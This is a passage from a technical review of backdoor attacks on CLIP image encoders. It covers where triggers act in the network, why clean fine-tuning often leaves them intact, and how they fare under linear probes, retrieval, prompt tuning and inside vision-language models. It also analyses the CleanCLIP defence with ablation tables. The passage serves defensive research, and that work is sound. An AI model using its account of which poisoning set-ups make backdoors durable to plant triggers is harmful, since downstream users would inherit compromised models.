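Zero-shot classification picks the caption with the highest score, so a trigger can make the target caption win even if the image's embedding keeps much of its original direction. The distance between the embeddings of an image and its triggered copy is therefore a poor guide to how often the attack succeeds.

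The embeddings of poisoned images also stand out from those around them. Huang et al. (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, find them with local outlier detectors, which compare the density of points around an embedding with the density around its neighbours. They also report that the original CC3M dataset contains an unintentional backdoor, which a popular open-source CLIP model has learned. Bansal and colleagues assumed that their copy of CC3M was clean, so their "clean" encoder may contain an unintentional backdoor too. This probably has little effect on the distances above, which depend on a different trigger.

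Triggered images may match the target text more narrowly than real images of the target class do. According to *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, a benign image lies close to its predicted caption and to other captions with the same meaning, while a triggered image matches the target text only shallowly. This suggests that the encoder links the trigger to a small region of the embedding space and does not place triggered images among real images of the target class.

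### Where the backdoor sits in the network

A vision transformer divides an image into squares and represents each one as a vector. In every layer, attention heads pass information between the squares, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each vector separately. Each component adds its output to a running total, so the final embedding is roughly a sum:

$$f_I(x) \approx \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h}(x) + \sum_{l} m_l(x)$$

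where $a_{l,h}$ is the contribution of attention head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ that of the MLP in layer $l$.

*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of decomposition to see which contributions a backdoor alters. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, most of them in the last layer. Triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected MLPs in several late layers. Some heads in the last layer kept their original roles, such as representing colour or location. The paper also reports that repairing the affected heads while the model is in use works as a defence. This is better evidence that those heads matter than a change in their output would be.

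The difference may arise because a 16 × 16 patch touches at most four of the 49 squares in a ViT-B/32 image, and only attention can carry information from those squares to the rest of the network. A whole-image trigger is already present in every square, so the MLPs can respond to it directly. This conjecture doesn't carry over neatly to the ResNet-50 encoders in the founding experiments, which consist mostly of convolutions.

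*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) compared the attention heads of two CIFAR-10 classifiers built on CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, one trained on clean data and one with a BadNet backdoor. It used a method that describes in words what each head responds to. The trigger changed these descriptions considerably in the backdoored model but left them largely the same in the clean one.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the type of trigger affects what else the encoder becomes sensitive to. They altered each of 256 ImageNet images in two ways, once with a faint change to the whole image and once with a 32 × 32 patch in the centre. They optimised both changes to move the embedding as far as possible from the original, without using the real trigger or the target label. They then measured how much the optimisation had raised the probability of the target class compared with a random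 starting pattern.

| Backdoor | Rise from whole-image change | Rise from local patch |
|---|---|---|
| BadVision (whole-image trigger) | 30.61 points | 0.03 points |
| BadCLIP (patch trigger) | 0.11 points | 3.43 points |

The target class rose more than any of the other 999 when the alteration matched the type of trigger. BadCLIP's real trigger was a smaller patch in the bottom-right corner, but a larger patch elsewhere in the image still pushed images towards the target class, so the encoder is sensitive to more than the exact trigger. However, a rise of 3.43 points is usually far too small to change the predicted class.

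The two encoders also differ in their training data and attack method, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the trigger's shape. An experiment in the appendix comes closer, in which Wang and colleagues built a BadCLIP model with "banana" as the target and applied the adversarial patch from InverTune, another defence. With the original patch trigger, the model classified 76% of images carrying the adversarial patch as "banana". After they replaced the trigger with a whole-image pattern and kept the target, the model classified 73% as "screen", and the adversarial patch barely changed the share classified as "banana".

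Researchers have also looked for the backdoor in the weights themselves. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder on labelled data with a poisoning rate of 3%. Starting from the backdoored weights $\theta_b$, they trained further on 2,000 triggered examples to get $\theta_{b+t}$. The difference between the two gives an estimate of the backdoor's direction in weight space, which they then subtracted:

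$$\hat{\theta}_c = \theta_b - \alpha\,(\theta_{b+t} - \theta_b)$$

$\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. On ImageNet, the subtraction reduced the Blended ASR from 99.91% to 0% and the BadNet ASR from 93.56% to 1.96%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.4 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. If the backdoor and ordinary recognition had depended on the same direction in weight space, the subtraction should have damaged both. The small loss of accuracy shows that they are largely but not completely separate. Abdelraheem and colleagues implanted these backdoors by fine-tuning with a frozen text encoder, so a backdoor learned during pretraining may be harder to separate from the rest of the model.

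### Why clean data can leave it there

When a user continues contrastive training on clean pairs, the loss contains the embeddings of clean images and their captions, but no term for $f_I(x \oplus b)$, the embedding of a triggered image. Two encoders that produce the same embedding for every clean image get the same loss, even if only one has a backdoor. Clean training therefore doesn't directly constrain the encoder's response to the trigger.

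It can still change that response, because the encoder uses the same weights for both kinds of image. Let $L_{\text{clean}}$ be the loss on clean pairs and $L_{\text{bd}}$ the loss on triggered images paired with target captions, which is low while the backdoor works. After one small step of gradient descent on clean data with learning rate $\eta$, the backdoor loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}} \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{clean}}, \nabla L_{\text{bd}} \rangle$$

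If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the backdoor loss rises and the association weakens. If they are perpendicular, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor. The effect is also small when either gradient is small. An encoder that already fits the clean data well has a small clean gradient, and a backdoor that works well has a small gradient because its loss is near a minimum.

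On this account, the encoder forgets the backdoor as a side effect of changes that training makes for other reasons. Forgetting should depend on how far the weights move and how much those changes overlap with the weights behind the backdoor. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman argue that poisoned pairs resemble no clean category, so their gradients align poorly with those of clean pairs and the encoder learns them slowly early in pretraining. Poor alignment would also make the backdoor hard to undo later.

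Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), who study attacks on contrastive models, write that existing backdoors tend to lose their effect under fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues found that the distance between images and their triggered copies fell well below 1.62 after their cleaning methods. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning erases the backdoor as the encoder adapts to new data. Singh and colleagues built a cleaning method on a similar assumption, that the association between trigger and target breaks once the embeddings move far enough from those of the poisoned model.

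This account fits the published results, but most of them show only whether the backdoor survived. A study of ordinary classifiers, a study of vision-language adapters, and *GARD* come closer to testing the mechanism.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data and tracked their clean and backdoor losses. The experiments covered four attacks outside the CLIP setting, and they used all the available clean samples so that a surviving backdoor couldn't be blamed on a shortage of data. The models often remained in a region where the backdoor loss was low, and the paper concludes that minimising the clean loss isn't enough to move them out of it.

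In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared how poisoned and clean fine-tuning changed the weights of adapters, the small networks that connect an image encoder to a language model. Most of the main directions of change matched to within 30 degrees, but under each of six attacks one was more than 70 degrees away from the clean ones. Removing that direction reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. Keeping only that direction gave a low success rate too, so the backdoor also depends on weight changes that serve the ordinary task. After further fine-tuning on clean data, at least 93% of the weight change along the backdoor's direction remained, measured by its squared size. These adapters are not CLIP encoders, but this result would be expected if clean updates run mostly perpendicular to the backdoor.

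In an ablation that is the closest test in CLIP itself, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored ViT-B/32 encoders on 20,000 clean ImageNet images using only the contrastive loss. BadCLIP's success rate barely changed, from 99.94% to 99.90%, while BadVision's fell from 99.56% to 73.87%. The learning rate was only 0.0000045, and a higher one might have caused more forgetting. But clean accuracy rose by about two percentage points in both models, so the training did change the encoders, even though it left the BadCLIP model's response to the trigger almost intact.

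## Does the backdoor still work when the encoder is frozen?

Freezing an encoder keeps the backdoor in its weights, but the attack works only if whatever the user puts on top of the encoder also turns the embedding of a triggered image into the target label. Caption retrieval does this about as reliably as zero-shot classification. For linear probes, attack success rates range from 0.01% to 99.14%, and the same kind of trigger can succeed in one paper and fail in another.

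### What a linear probe does with a triggered image

Zero-shot classification and a linear probe both compare an image embedding $e$ with one vector per class. In zero-shot classification that vector is the caption embedding $T_k$, and the target label $t$ wins if

$$\langle e, T_t\rangle > \langle e, T_k\rangle \quad \text{for every } k \neq t$$

A probe replaces the captions with weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$, so the condition becomes

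$$\langle e, w_t\rangle + b_t > \langle e, w_k\rangle + b_k \quad \text{for every } k \neq t$$

The user fits the weights on clean labelled images. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for $w_k$ is

$$\sum_i \left(p_{ik} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\right) e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of training image $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the probe currently gives to class $k$. The term $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ equals 1 if the image belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of clean image embeddings. If those embeddings have almost no component in some direction, the weights in that direction grow slowly, and regularisation keeps them small.

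During poisoned training, the contrastive loss can align the trigger with the caption embeddings of the target class, such as "banana", along a direction that ordinary photos rarely use. This alignment affects zero-shot classification, which compares images with caption embeddings, but may have no effect on a linear probe trained on ordinary photos.

Suppose embeddings have three coordinates that matter: one for dog features, one for banana features, and one that only the trigger uses. The dog caption's embedding is (0.3, 0, 0) and the banana caption's is (0, 0.3, 0.4). A probe fitted on clean photos has the weights (1, 0, 0) for dogs and (0, 1, 0) for bananas.

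| Image | Embedding | Zero-shot: dog / banana | Probe: dog / banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | (1, 0, 0) | 0.30 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Dog photo, trigger adds only its own direction | (0.5, 0, 0.87) | 0.15 / 0.35 | 0.5 / 0 |
| Dog photo, trigger also adds banana features | (0.5, 0.7, 0.5) | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.5 / 0.7 |

Both triggered photos become bananas in zero-shot classification, but only the second fools the probe.

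However, a probe can classify triggered images as bananas even if their embeddings don't resemble those of real bananas. A probe assigns every point in the embedding space to some class, including points far from all its training images. If triggered images form a tight cluster in such a region, the probe will probably assign most of them to the same class, which may or may not be the target. The ASR under a probe could be close to zero for one encoder and very high for another, even if both backdoors work well zero-shot.

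### Two results that appear to conflict

Carlini and Terzis tested the encoders they had poisoned both as zero-shot classifiers and with a probe trained on the frozen encoder. In targeted poisoning, the probe misclassified the chosen image if and only if the zero-shot classifier did. But with backdoors, some encoders that were vulnerable as zero-shot classifiers were not vulnerable with a probe. Carlini and Terzis left explaining this difference to future work.

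Bansal and colleagues found that a backdoor did carry over to a linear classifier fitted on clean ImageNet data. The classifier used an encoder trained on CC3M with 1,500 BadNet pairs. Its ASR was 89.81%, about ten percentage points below the zero-shot rate for the same poisoning set-up. After they fine-tuned the encoder with CleanCLIP and fitted a new classifier, the ASR was 3.73% and clean accuracy stayed at 40%. They report similar behaviour for other attacks but give no figures.

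The two findings are compatible, because Carlini and Terzis claim only that a backdoor can fail under a probe, and Bansal and colleagues describe one encoder whose backdoor survived. The backdoors also differed in strength. With 300 poisoned pairs, Carlini and Terzis reached a zero-shot ASR of only about 50%, so many triggered images must have been close to a decision boundary or on the side where the attack fails. A probe draws new boundaries, and a weak backdoor has little margin to survive the change. But Carlini and Terzis also trained encoders with 1,500 poisoned pairs, and they do not say at which poisoning rates the attack failed under the probe.

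Bansal and colleagues also measured where clean banana images lie in the poisoned encoder's embedding space. These images were among the other clean images, at an average distance of 1.5 from the triggered ones, which is a cosine similarity of only 0.25 on the scale $2 - 2\cos$. The ASR under the probe can therefore be high even when triggered images are far from real bananas. This fits better with an isolated cluster of triggered images that happens to fall on the target's side of the probe's boundaries.

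After CleanCLIP, the distance between clean banana images and triggered images was 0.5, a cosine of 0.75. The triggered images were much closer to the bananas than before, but the probe classified far fewer of them as bananas. This makes sense if they had also moved back towards their own classes, since a classifier compares scores across classes.

### The same kind of trigger in a republished checkpoint

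Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared six attacks under the same probe in *BadCLIP*. They trained OpenAI's CLIP for 10 more epochs on 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, then fitted the probe on 50,000 clean ImageNet images. Besides BadNet and Blended, they tested their own attack, also called BadCLIP, and three others: SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern; SSBA, which generates a different invisible trigger for each image; and TrojanVQA, which comes from research on visual question answering.

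| Attack | Zero-shot ASR | Probe ASR | Probe ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 96.34% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Blended | 97.69% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| SIG | 80.38% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| SSBA | 50.28% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| TrojanVQA | 98.21% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 99.14% | 66.40% |

Clean accuracy under the probe was about 64% in all six cases before cleaning and 63% after. Five of the attacks succeeded at or near the 0.1% rate expected from random guessing, while BadCLIP worked slightly better than it did zero-shot. Liang and colleagues' conclusion that existing backdoors cannot survive in downstream tasks is too general, because the BadNet backdoor of Bansal and colleagues reached 89.81%.

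A low ASR here doesn't show that the probe classified triggered images correctly. If the probe labeled the whole cluster of triggered images "screen" instead of "banana", the ASR would be zero and every prediction would still be wrong. Accuracy on triggered images would distinguish a harmless trigger from one that makes the probe choose a wrong class other than the attacker's target, but the comparison includes only clean accuracy and ASR.

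### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

The main differences between the three experiments are below. For Liang and colleagues, the table shows their BadNet run.

| | Carlini and Terzis | Bansal and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | scratch | scratch | OpenAI's CLIP |
| Poisoned pairs | about 150, 300 or 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Epochs with poison | 30 | 64 | 10 |
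| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |
| Images used to fit the probe | 50,000 | not stated | 50,000 |
| Probe result | backdoor can fail | 89.81% | 0.18% |

Both encoders were trained with 1,500 poisoned pairs, so the number of poisoned pairs alone cannot explain the gap between 89.81% and 0.18%. It may still explain some of the failures Carlini and Terzis saw, but they give no breakdown by poisoning rate.

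The size of the probe's training set is harder to rule out. Bansal and colleagues' probe had a clean accuracy of 40%, compared with 33.2% for a probe on the undefended CC3M model in Yang and colleagues' *Better Safe than Sorry*. The higher accuracy could mean that Bansal and colleagues used more than 50,000 images, but the encoders also differ. More images might lead the probe to put more weight on rarely used directions, which could help or hurt the attacker. BadCLIP succeeded against a probe trained on 50,000 clean images, so that many images don't reliably protect a user.

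A more plausible cause is how thoroughly training built the trigger into the image encoder. Bansal and colleagues showed their encoder poisoned pairs 96,000 times, while Liang and colleagues did so 15,000 times and started with a learning rate 500 times lower. This gentler training may have changed the embeddings just enough to make the banana caption the closest match, while leaving most of the information that a probe uses to recognise a dog. That would explain the gap, but none of the three papers tests encoders trained in both ways with the same probe.

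Liang and colleagues' detection results count against another possible explanation, that poisoning the checkpoint mainly changed the text encoder, which a probe ignores. They used DECREE, which looks for a small pattern that makes an image encoder give different images similar embeddings. A score below 0.1 means the pattern is small relative to the largest possible one, which suggests a backdoor. The clean encoder scored 0.167, the Blended encoder 0.048 and the TrojanVQA encoder 0.017. Poisoning had evidently changed both backdoored image encoders, although their triggers almost never produced the target label under a probe.

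The best evidence concerns how the trigger relates to real images of the target class. BadCLIP optimises its patch so that triggered images move towards real banana photos as well as banana captions, as in the last row of the invented example, and the attack carried over to the probe. The comparison holds the starting model, the number of poisoned pairs and the probe constant. But BadCLIP also selects which images to poison, and its ablation measures each component's effect only in zero-shot classification, so the experiment can't show that proximity to real bananas caused the difference.

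None of this explains why targeted poisoning always carried over in Carlini and Terzis's experiments. Training also pulls the poisoned image towards captions rather than directly towards photos of the target class, so one would expect the two classifiers to disagree at least sometimes.

### Other probes and other label sets

Many defence papers report linear-probe accuracy, but usually on clean images. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Yang and colleagues fit probes on ten datasets, including pets, cars, aircraft and textures, to check whether their pretraining defence, RoCLIP, damages the encoder's features. RoCLIP raised probe accuracy on nine of the ten. In their 2024 paper, it lowered probe accuracy by an average of 8.3 points. The later experiment used three times as much data and applied RoCLIP's caption matching more often, and the undefended model trained for twice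 as many epochs. Neither set of results shows how a probe classifies triggered images.

The 2024 paper includes one test of an attack under a probe. The attacker adds the trigger only to images of the target class and leaves their captions correct, hoping that the self-supervised part of the defence will cluster them. With a poisoning rate of up to 0.15% in a million CC3M pairs, the attack success rate under the probe was 0% for the defended encoder. Yang and colleagues report that 94.5% of the triggered images ended up in the set that the defence excludes from the contrastive loss. Without the probe result for an undefended encoder, it is unclear whether the defence stopped the attack or the attack would have failed anyway.

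Most of the ten datasets also lack a "banana" class, which ImageNet has. A probe trained on aircraft types, for example, cannot output the target label, so the ASR is meaningless. The trigger may still cause errors. Because triggered images have similar embeddings, many of them would probably receive the same aircraft label, but the attacker could not choose it in advance without knowing the user's task. Accuracy on triggered images is the more useful measure here too.

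An attacker who knows the downstream task can tailor the backdoor to it. In *BadEncoder* (2021), an early attack on pretrained image encoders, the attacker chooses a downstream dataset and a target class, then retrains the image encoder directly instead of adding poisoned pairs to its training data. The retraining pulls the embeddings of triggered images towards those of real images from the target class. For CLIP, it ran for 200 epochs on the CIFAR-10 training images, or 10 million image presentations, at a learning rate of 0.000001. The backdoor had high success rates both zero-shot and with classifiers trained on labelled images, and accuracy on clean images held up.

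*BadEncoder* shows that freezing an encoder offers no protection against an attacker who trained it with a later classifier in mind. It is poor evidence about what a web attacker can do, because a web attacker controls neither the loss nor the number of epochs. Like BadCLIP, the attack trains the encoder to embed triggered images near real images of the target class, and both attacks work on classifiers that never use the text encoder.

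### Caption retrieval

In caption retrieval, the system embeds an image and returns the most similar captions from a collection. It uses both encoders and the same cosine similarities as zero-shot classification, so a backdoor that works in zero-shot classification should work nearly as well in retrieval.

Singh and colleagues measured attack success on 5,000 validation examples from MSCOCO, counting an attack as successful if the target appeared in any of the model's five highest-ranked captions. Before any cleaning, their ResNet-50 models had attack success rates between 97.4% and 99.9% across eight attacks. On clean images, top-five retrieval still worked about 73% of the time.

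Attack success rates (ASR) for the ViT-B/32 encoder ranged more widely, from 59.9% for Blended with random noise to 99.9% for Blended with triangles. The 59.9% is low mostly because the backdoor was weak, since the same model had a zero-shot ASR of only 50.9%.

Allowing five captions can make retrieval look more vulnerable than classification. On the ResNet-50, Blended with triangles reached 98.2% in retrieval and 85.7% in zero-shot ImageNet classification. The test images and captions also differ, so the gap isn't due to the scoring rule alone. Retrieval isn't always easier to attack, either. On the ViT-B/32, BadNet with random noise reached 85.6% in retrieval and 89.9% in classification.

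The attack also depends on which captions are available. If none are about bananas, the system can't return a banana caption, although the trigger could still push the correct caption out of the top five. In a search engine that ranks images for a text query, the same similarity should move triggered images up the results for "banana". That might be more useful to an attacker than a false caption, but Singh and colleagues tested only image-to-text retrieval.

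### Learned prompts

Prompt tuning replaces the fixed wording of a caption with learned vectors, which the user fits on a small labelled dataset. Learned text prompts change only the class vectors $T_k$, so each triggered image keeps its original embedding. The method lies between zero-shot classification and a linear probe, because clean images determine the new class vectors, as in a probe, but the text encoder must still produce them. If tuning moves the vectors only slightly, an inherited backdoor should keep most of its zero-shot strength. Learned visual prompts add trainable pixels or tokens to the image input, so they do change the embeddings of triggered images.

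Prompts can also serve as a defence. Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), proposed in 2025, learns text prompts that counteract a backdoor in the encoder, with a reported average attack success rate of 0.39%. The image encoder remains poisoned, so the protection depends on the tuned prompts. Someone who later uses the same encoder with ordinary captions or a probe would have no reason to expect a similar result.

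A clean encoder can also acquire a backdoor at this stage. *BadCLIP* (2023), an unrelated paper with the same name as the attack above, plants a backdoor during prompt learning. Its ASR exceeded 99% with prompts of 4, 8 and 16 learned vectors. ASR was high even with only a few labelled images per class, though both ASR and clean accuracy rose as the number of images grew from 1 to 16. These figures come from poisoned tuning, so they don't measure how well a backdoor from pretraining survives clean prompt tuning.

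### Encoders inside larger models

Large vision-language models such as LLaVA, VILA and CogVLM contain CLIP's image encoder, so one poisoned encoder could affect all of them, even if their developers trained every other part on clean data.

A high zero-shot ASR is weak evidence that this would happen, because the language model does not compare the final image embedding with a list of captions. It receives the encoder's output through an adapter trained on clean images, much as a probe is. If a trigger moves an image close to real photos of bananas, the model will probably describe a banana, but the description is much harder to predict if the trigger moves the image to a region that no clean image occupies.

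The backdoor's effect also depends on which encoder layer supplies the larger model's input. LLaVA-1.5 uses the vectors for individual image squares from the encoder's second-to-last layer. In the encoders that He and colleagues examined, patch triggers acted mainly on the last layer, which LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use, so some patch backdoors may be much weaker inside LLaVA than in zero-shot classification. Whole-image triggers acted on several late layers, so more of their effect could reach the language model.

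## How much does contrastive fine-tuning on clean pairs reduce attack success?

In the first encoders tested, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on clean pairs with the plain contrastive loss left the backdoor almost intact. Their CleanCLIP method, which adds a self-supervised loss, cut the attack success rate for a noise patch from 99.94% to 10.46% and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below come from encoders they trained from scratch on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs.

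### The plain contrastive loss

Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders on 100,000 clean CC3M pairs for 10 epochs, in batches of 64. Counting repeats, this came to one million pairs, compared with 192 million during pretraining. The learning rate started at 0.00001, a fiftieth of the pretraining rate.

The attack success rate fell from 99.94% to 99.8% for BadNet, from 99.45% to 99.0% for Blended and from 99.17% to 98.0% for WaNet. Only the label-consistent attack's rate fell much, from 83.58% to 70.12%. Its backdoor was already weaker before fine-tuning, perhaps because an encoder can match a picture of a banana to a caption about bananas without using the patch. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point in all four models.

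The embeddings hardly moved either. In workshop slides, Bansal and colleagues give the average distance between an image and its triggered copy as 1.62 before this fine-tuning and 1.58 after it. On the scale $2 - 2\cos$, the cosine similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.21, compared with 0.80 for an encoder trained on clean data.

One reason, as described earlier, is that training on clean pairs affects the response to the trigger only indirectly. Another is probably the choice of data. The 100,000 pairs came from the same CC3M collection as the pretraining data, so the encoder had already trained on them 64 times. It had little left to learn from them, so the gradients were small and changed the weights very little.

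Plain contrastive fine-tuning might therefore remove more of a backdoor when the pairs are new to the encoder. In the ablation by Wang and colleagues described earlier, which used ImageNet images, this fine-tuning lowered the success rate of a whole-image backdoor by about 26 points but barely changed that of an optimised patch.

### The CleanCLIP objective

CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss compares images only with images and texts only with texts. The training code makes an altered copy of every image and every caption in the batch. Let $u_j$ be the scaled embedding of image $I_j$, and $\tilde{u}_j$ that of its altered copy $\tilde{I}_j$. The probability of picking the image's own copy out of the $N$ altered copies in the batch is

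$$q_j^{\text{image}} = \frac{e^{\langle u_j,\,\tilde{u}_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\langle u_j,\,\tilde{u}_k\rangle/\tau}}$$

and $q_j^{\text{text}}$ is the same probability for caption $j$. The self-supervised loss averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\log q_j^{\text{image}} + \log q_j^{\text{text}}\right)$$

CleanCLIP minimises the weighted sum $\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$, where the first term is the ordinary contrastive loss. Minimising the second term pulls each image towards its altered copy and away from altered copies of other images. Both weights are 1 by default.

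The altered images come from AutoAugment, a published collection of strong distortions such as rotations and colour changes. The altered captions come from Easy Data Augmentation, a similar tool for text. In one example from the slides, "A dog wearing sunglasses" becomes "A dog wearing shades".

Singh and colleagues estimate that CleanCLIP requires 1.5 times as much computation per step as plain contrastive training, because the altered copies need an extra forward pass through both encoders. Their estimate includes no backward pass for those copies. If gradients flow through them too, the total is closer to double.

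Bansal and colleagues reason that a backdoor depends on a false link between images and text, so training each encoder on its own kind of data should break that link. But neither the clean images nor their altered copies contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't act on it directly.

Training on distorted images could weaken the backdoor indirectly in two ways. First, if a distortion resembles the trigger, then $\tilde{I}_j$ resembles $I_j \oplus b$, and the loss pulls the embedding of something close to the triggered image back towards that of the original. Second, the distorted images are new to the encoder, unlike the CC3M pairs, so they should produce larger gradients and move the weights further, whatever the trigger looks like.

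### What does each term contribute?

Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned model with the contrastive loss alone, with the self-supervised loss alone, and with both, to measure the effect of each loss. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), with zero-shot clean accuracy in brackets.

| Fine-tuning loss | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% (19.06%) | 99.45% (18.33%) | 99.17% (18.83%) | 83.58% (19.33%) |
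| Contrastive | 99.8% (18.49%) | 99.0% (17.83%) | 98.0% (17.87%) | 70.12% (18.43%) |
| Self-supervised | 0.9% (13.05%) | 0.5% (11.09%) | 0.02% (12.79%) | 0.9% (13.43%) |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46% (18.10%) | 9.8% (18.14%) | 0.1% (18.69%) | 11.08% (18.99%) |

The self-supervised loss removes the backdoor and the contrastive loss preserves the encoder's ability to match images with captions. Against the BadNet attack, the self-supervised loss alone reduced the attack success rate to 0.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 19.06% to 13.05%.

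Accuracy suffers because, without the contrastive loss, nothing in training keeps the two encoders aligned. If the image encoder rotated all its embeddings by the same amount, every similarity between two images would stay the same, and so would $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$, but the image embeddings would no longer point towards those of their captions.

The same drift could account for part of the drop in attack success, because a backdoor is also a match between images and captions. The models kept between 60% and 70% of their clean accuracy but less than 2% of their ASR, so they can't have lost matching ability uniformly. But triggered images form a tight cluster, and a modest shift could move the whole cluster across a decision boundary. The low ASR is therefore weak evidence that the self-supervised loss alone erased the association.

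The evidence is better for the combined loss. After CleanCLIP, the distance between an image and its copy with the Blended trigger was 0.57, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.72. That closes most of the gap to the clean encoder's cosine similarity of 0.80. The triggered images also no longer formed a separate cluster.

CleanCLIP doesn't fully stop three of the four attacks. An ASR of 10.46% means that the model still classifies about 5,200 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as bananas when they carry the patch. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries ten different images has about a two-in-three chance of at least one success.

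The extra loss did not clearly reduce accuracy. Averaged over the four attacks, clean accuracy was 18.5% with CleanCLIP and 18.2% with the contrastive loss alone.

### The weight of the self-supervised loss

Bansal and colleagues kept $\lambda_1$ at 1 and set $\lambda_2$ to 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 for a model with the Blended backdoor. The attack success rate fell with each increase, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. For BadNet, they report an attack success rate of 10.46% with $\lambda_2$ at 1 and 7.7% with $\lambda_2$ at 8.

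Even with the self-supervised loss weighted at 8, the models did not lose accuracy as they had when trained on that loss alone. A small share of contrastive loss seems enough to keep images and captions aligned, so a defender could raise the weight with little loss of accuracy. However, Singh and colleagues later found that for a striped patch, even very large weights barely changed the attack success rate.

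### How many clean pairs does it take?

A defender's main effort goes into obtaining clean pairs, since someone has to check that none carry a trigger. Bansal and colleagues repeated the cleaning with smaller subsets of CC3M and measured each attack's success rate.

| Attack | 10,000 pairs | 50,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 53.00% | 50.32% | 10.46% |
| Label-consistent | 27.52% | 20.28% | 11.08% |
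| Blended | 5.9% | 1.74% | 7.2% |
| WaNet | 0.16% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

When clean pairs are few, fine-tuning removes triggers that cover the whole image more effectively than it removes patches. Ten thousand pairs, or 0.3% of the pretraining data, were enough to remove WaNet and most of Blended, but BadNet still worked on more than half of the test images. Bansal and colleagues conclude that it is harder to make a model forget visible patches than invisible triggers, although a person would spot the patches more easily. In these four attacks, the visible triggers are also the local ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether visibility or size matters.

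A smaller clean set also meant less training. At the default 10 epochs, 10,000 pairs give about 1,600 weight updates and 100,000 give about 15,600. Running 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs would separate the two effects, but the ablation doesn't include that run. If the number of updates matters rather than the number of pairs, a defender with few clean pairs could train for longer, as long as the encoder doesn't overfit.

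Small differences in this table probably mean little. Results against Blended got worse between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs. Blended's ASR with 100,000 pairs is 7.2% here but 9.8% in the comparison of the three losses, although the settings appear to be the same. The BadNet drop from 50.32% to 10.46% is much larger than these differences, but it is also based on one run per setting.

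A defender may also fail to get the fine-tuning data completely clean. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, tested CleanCLIP with a few poisoned pairs left in that data. It could still remove the backdoor from models pretrained with only the contrastive loss.

### Clean pairs from another source

A user who downloads an encoder may not have access to its training data. Bansal and colleagues therefore cleaned their CC3M models with 100,000 pairs from MSCOCO or from SBU Captions, a collection of a million captioned photographs.

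| Attack | No cleaning | MSCOCO | SBU Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.94% | 29.31% | 2.5% |
| Blended | 99.45% | 0% | 19.74% |
| WaNet | 99.17% | 3.79% | 5.4% |
| Label-consistent | 83.58% | 5.96% | 0.04% |
| Average | 95.53% | 9.76% | 6.92% |

With MSCOCO or SBU Captions pairs, the average attack success rate (ASR) is about as low as with CC3M pairs, but neither dataset is better against every attack. Fine-tuning on MSCOCO removed the Blended backdoor completely but left BadNet at 29.31% ASR, while SBU Captions did nearly the reverse. None of the published results explain this pattern, and some of it may be chance because each figure comes from a single run.

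Clean accuracy fell from about 19% to 15% with both sources. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to differences between CC3M and the new data, but the settings may be just as important. These runs used a learning rate of 0.0005, fifty times the default for CleanCLIP, and a self-supervised weight of 8. A rate that high would probably reduce accuracy on any data and weaken the backdoor more than the default would. Without a CC3M run at the same settings, the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate.

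Bansal and colleagues also say these settings gave their best results. A researcher who planted the trigger can choose settings by measuring the attack success rate, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy. Verma and colleagues treat this as a separate practical problem, because the defender must decide when to stop fine-tuning without knowing whether the backdoor is gone.

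### The number of poisoned pairs and the size of the pretraining set

Almost any number of poisoned pairs gave a high ASR before cleaning, but the number mattered more afterwards. With a self-supervised weight of 8, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 2.38% for the model poisoned with 75 BadNet pairs, 3.66% for 300 pairs and 7.7% for 1,500. This suggests that more poisoned pairs make a backdoor more durable, though a twentyfold increase only roughly tripled the remaining ASR.

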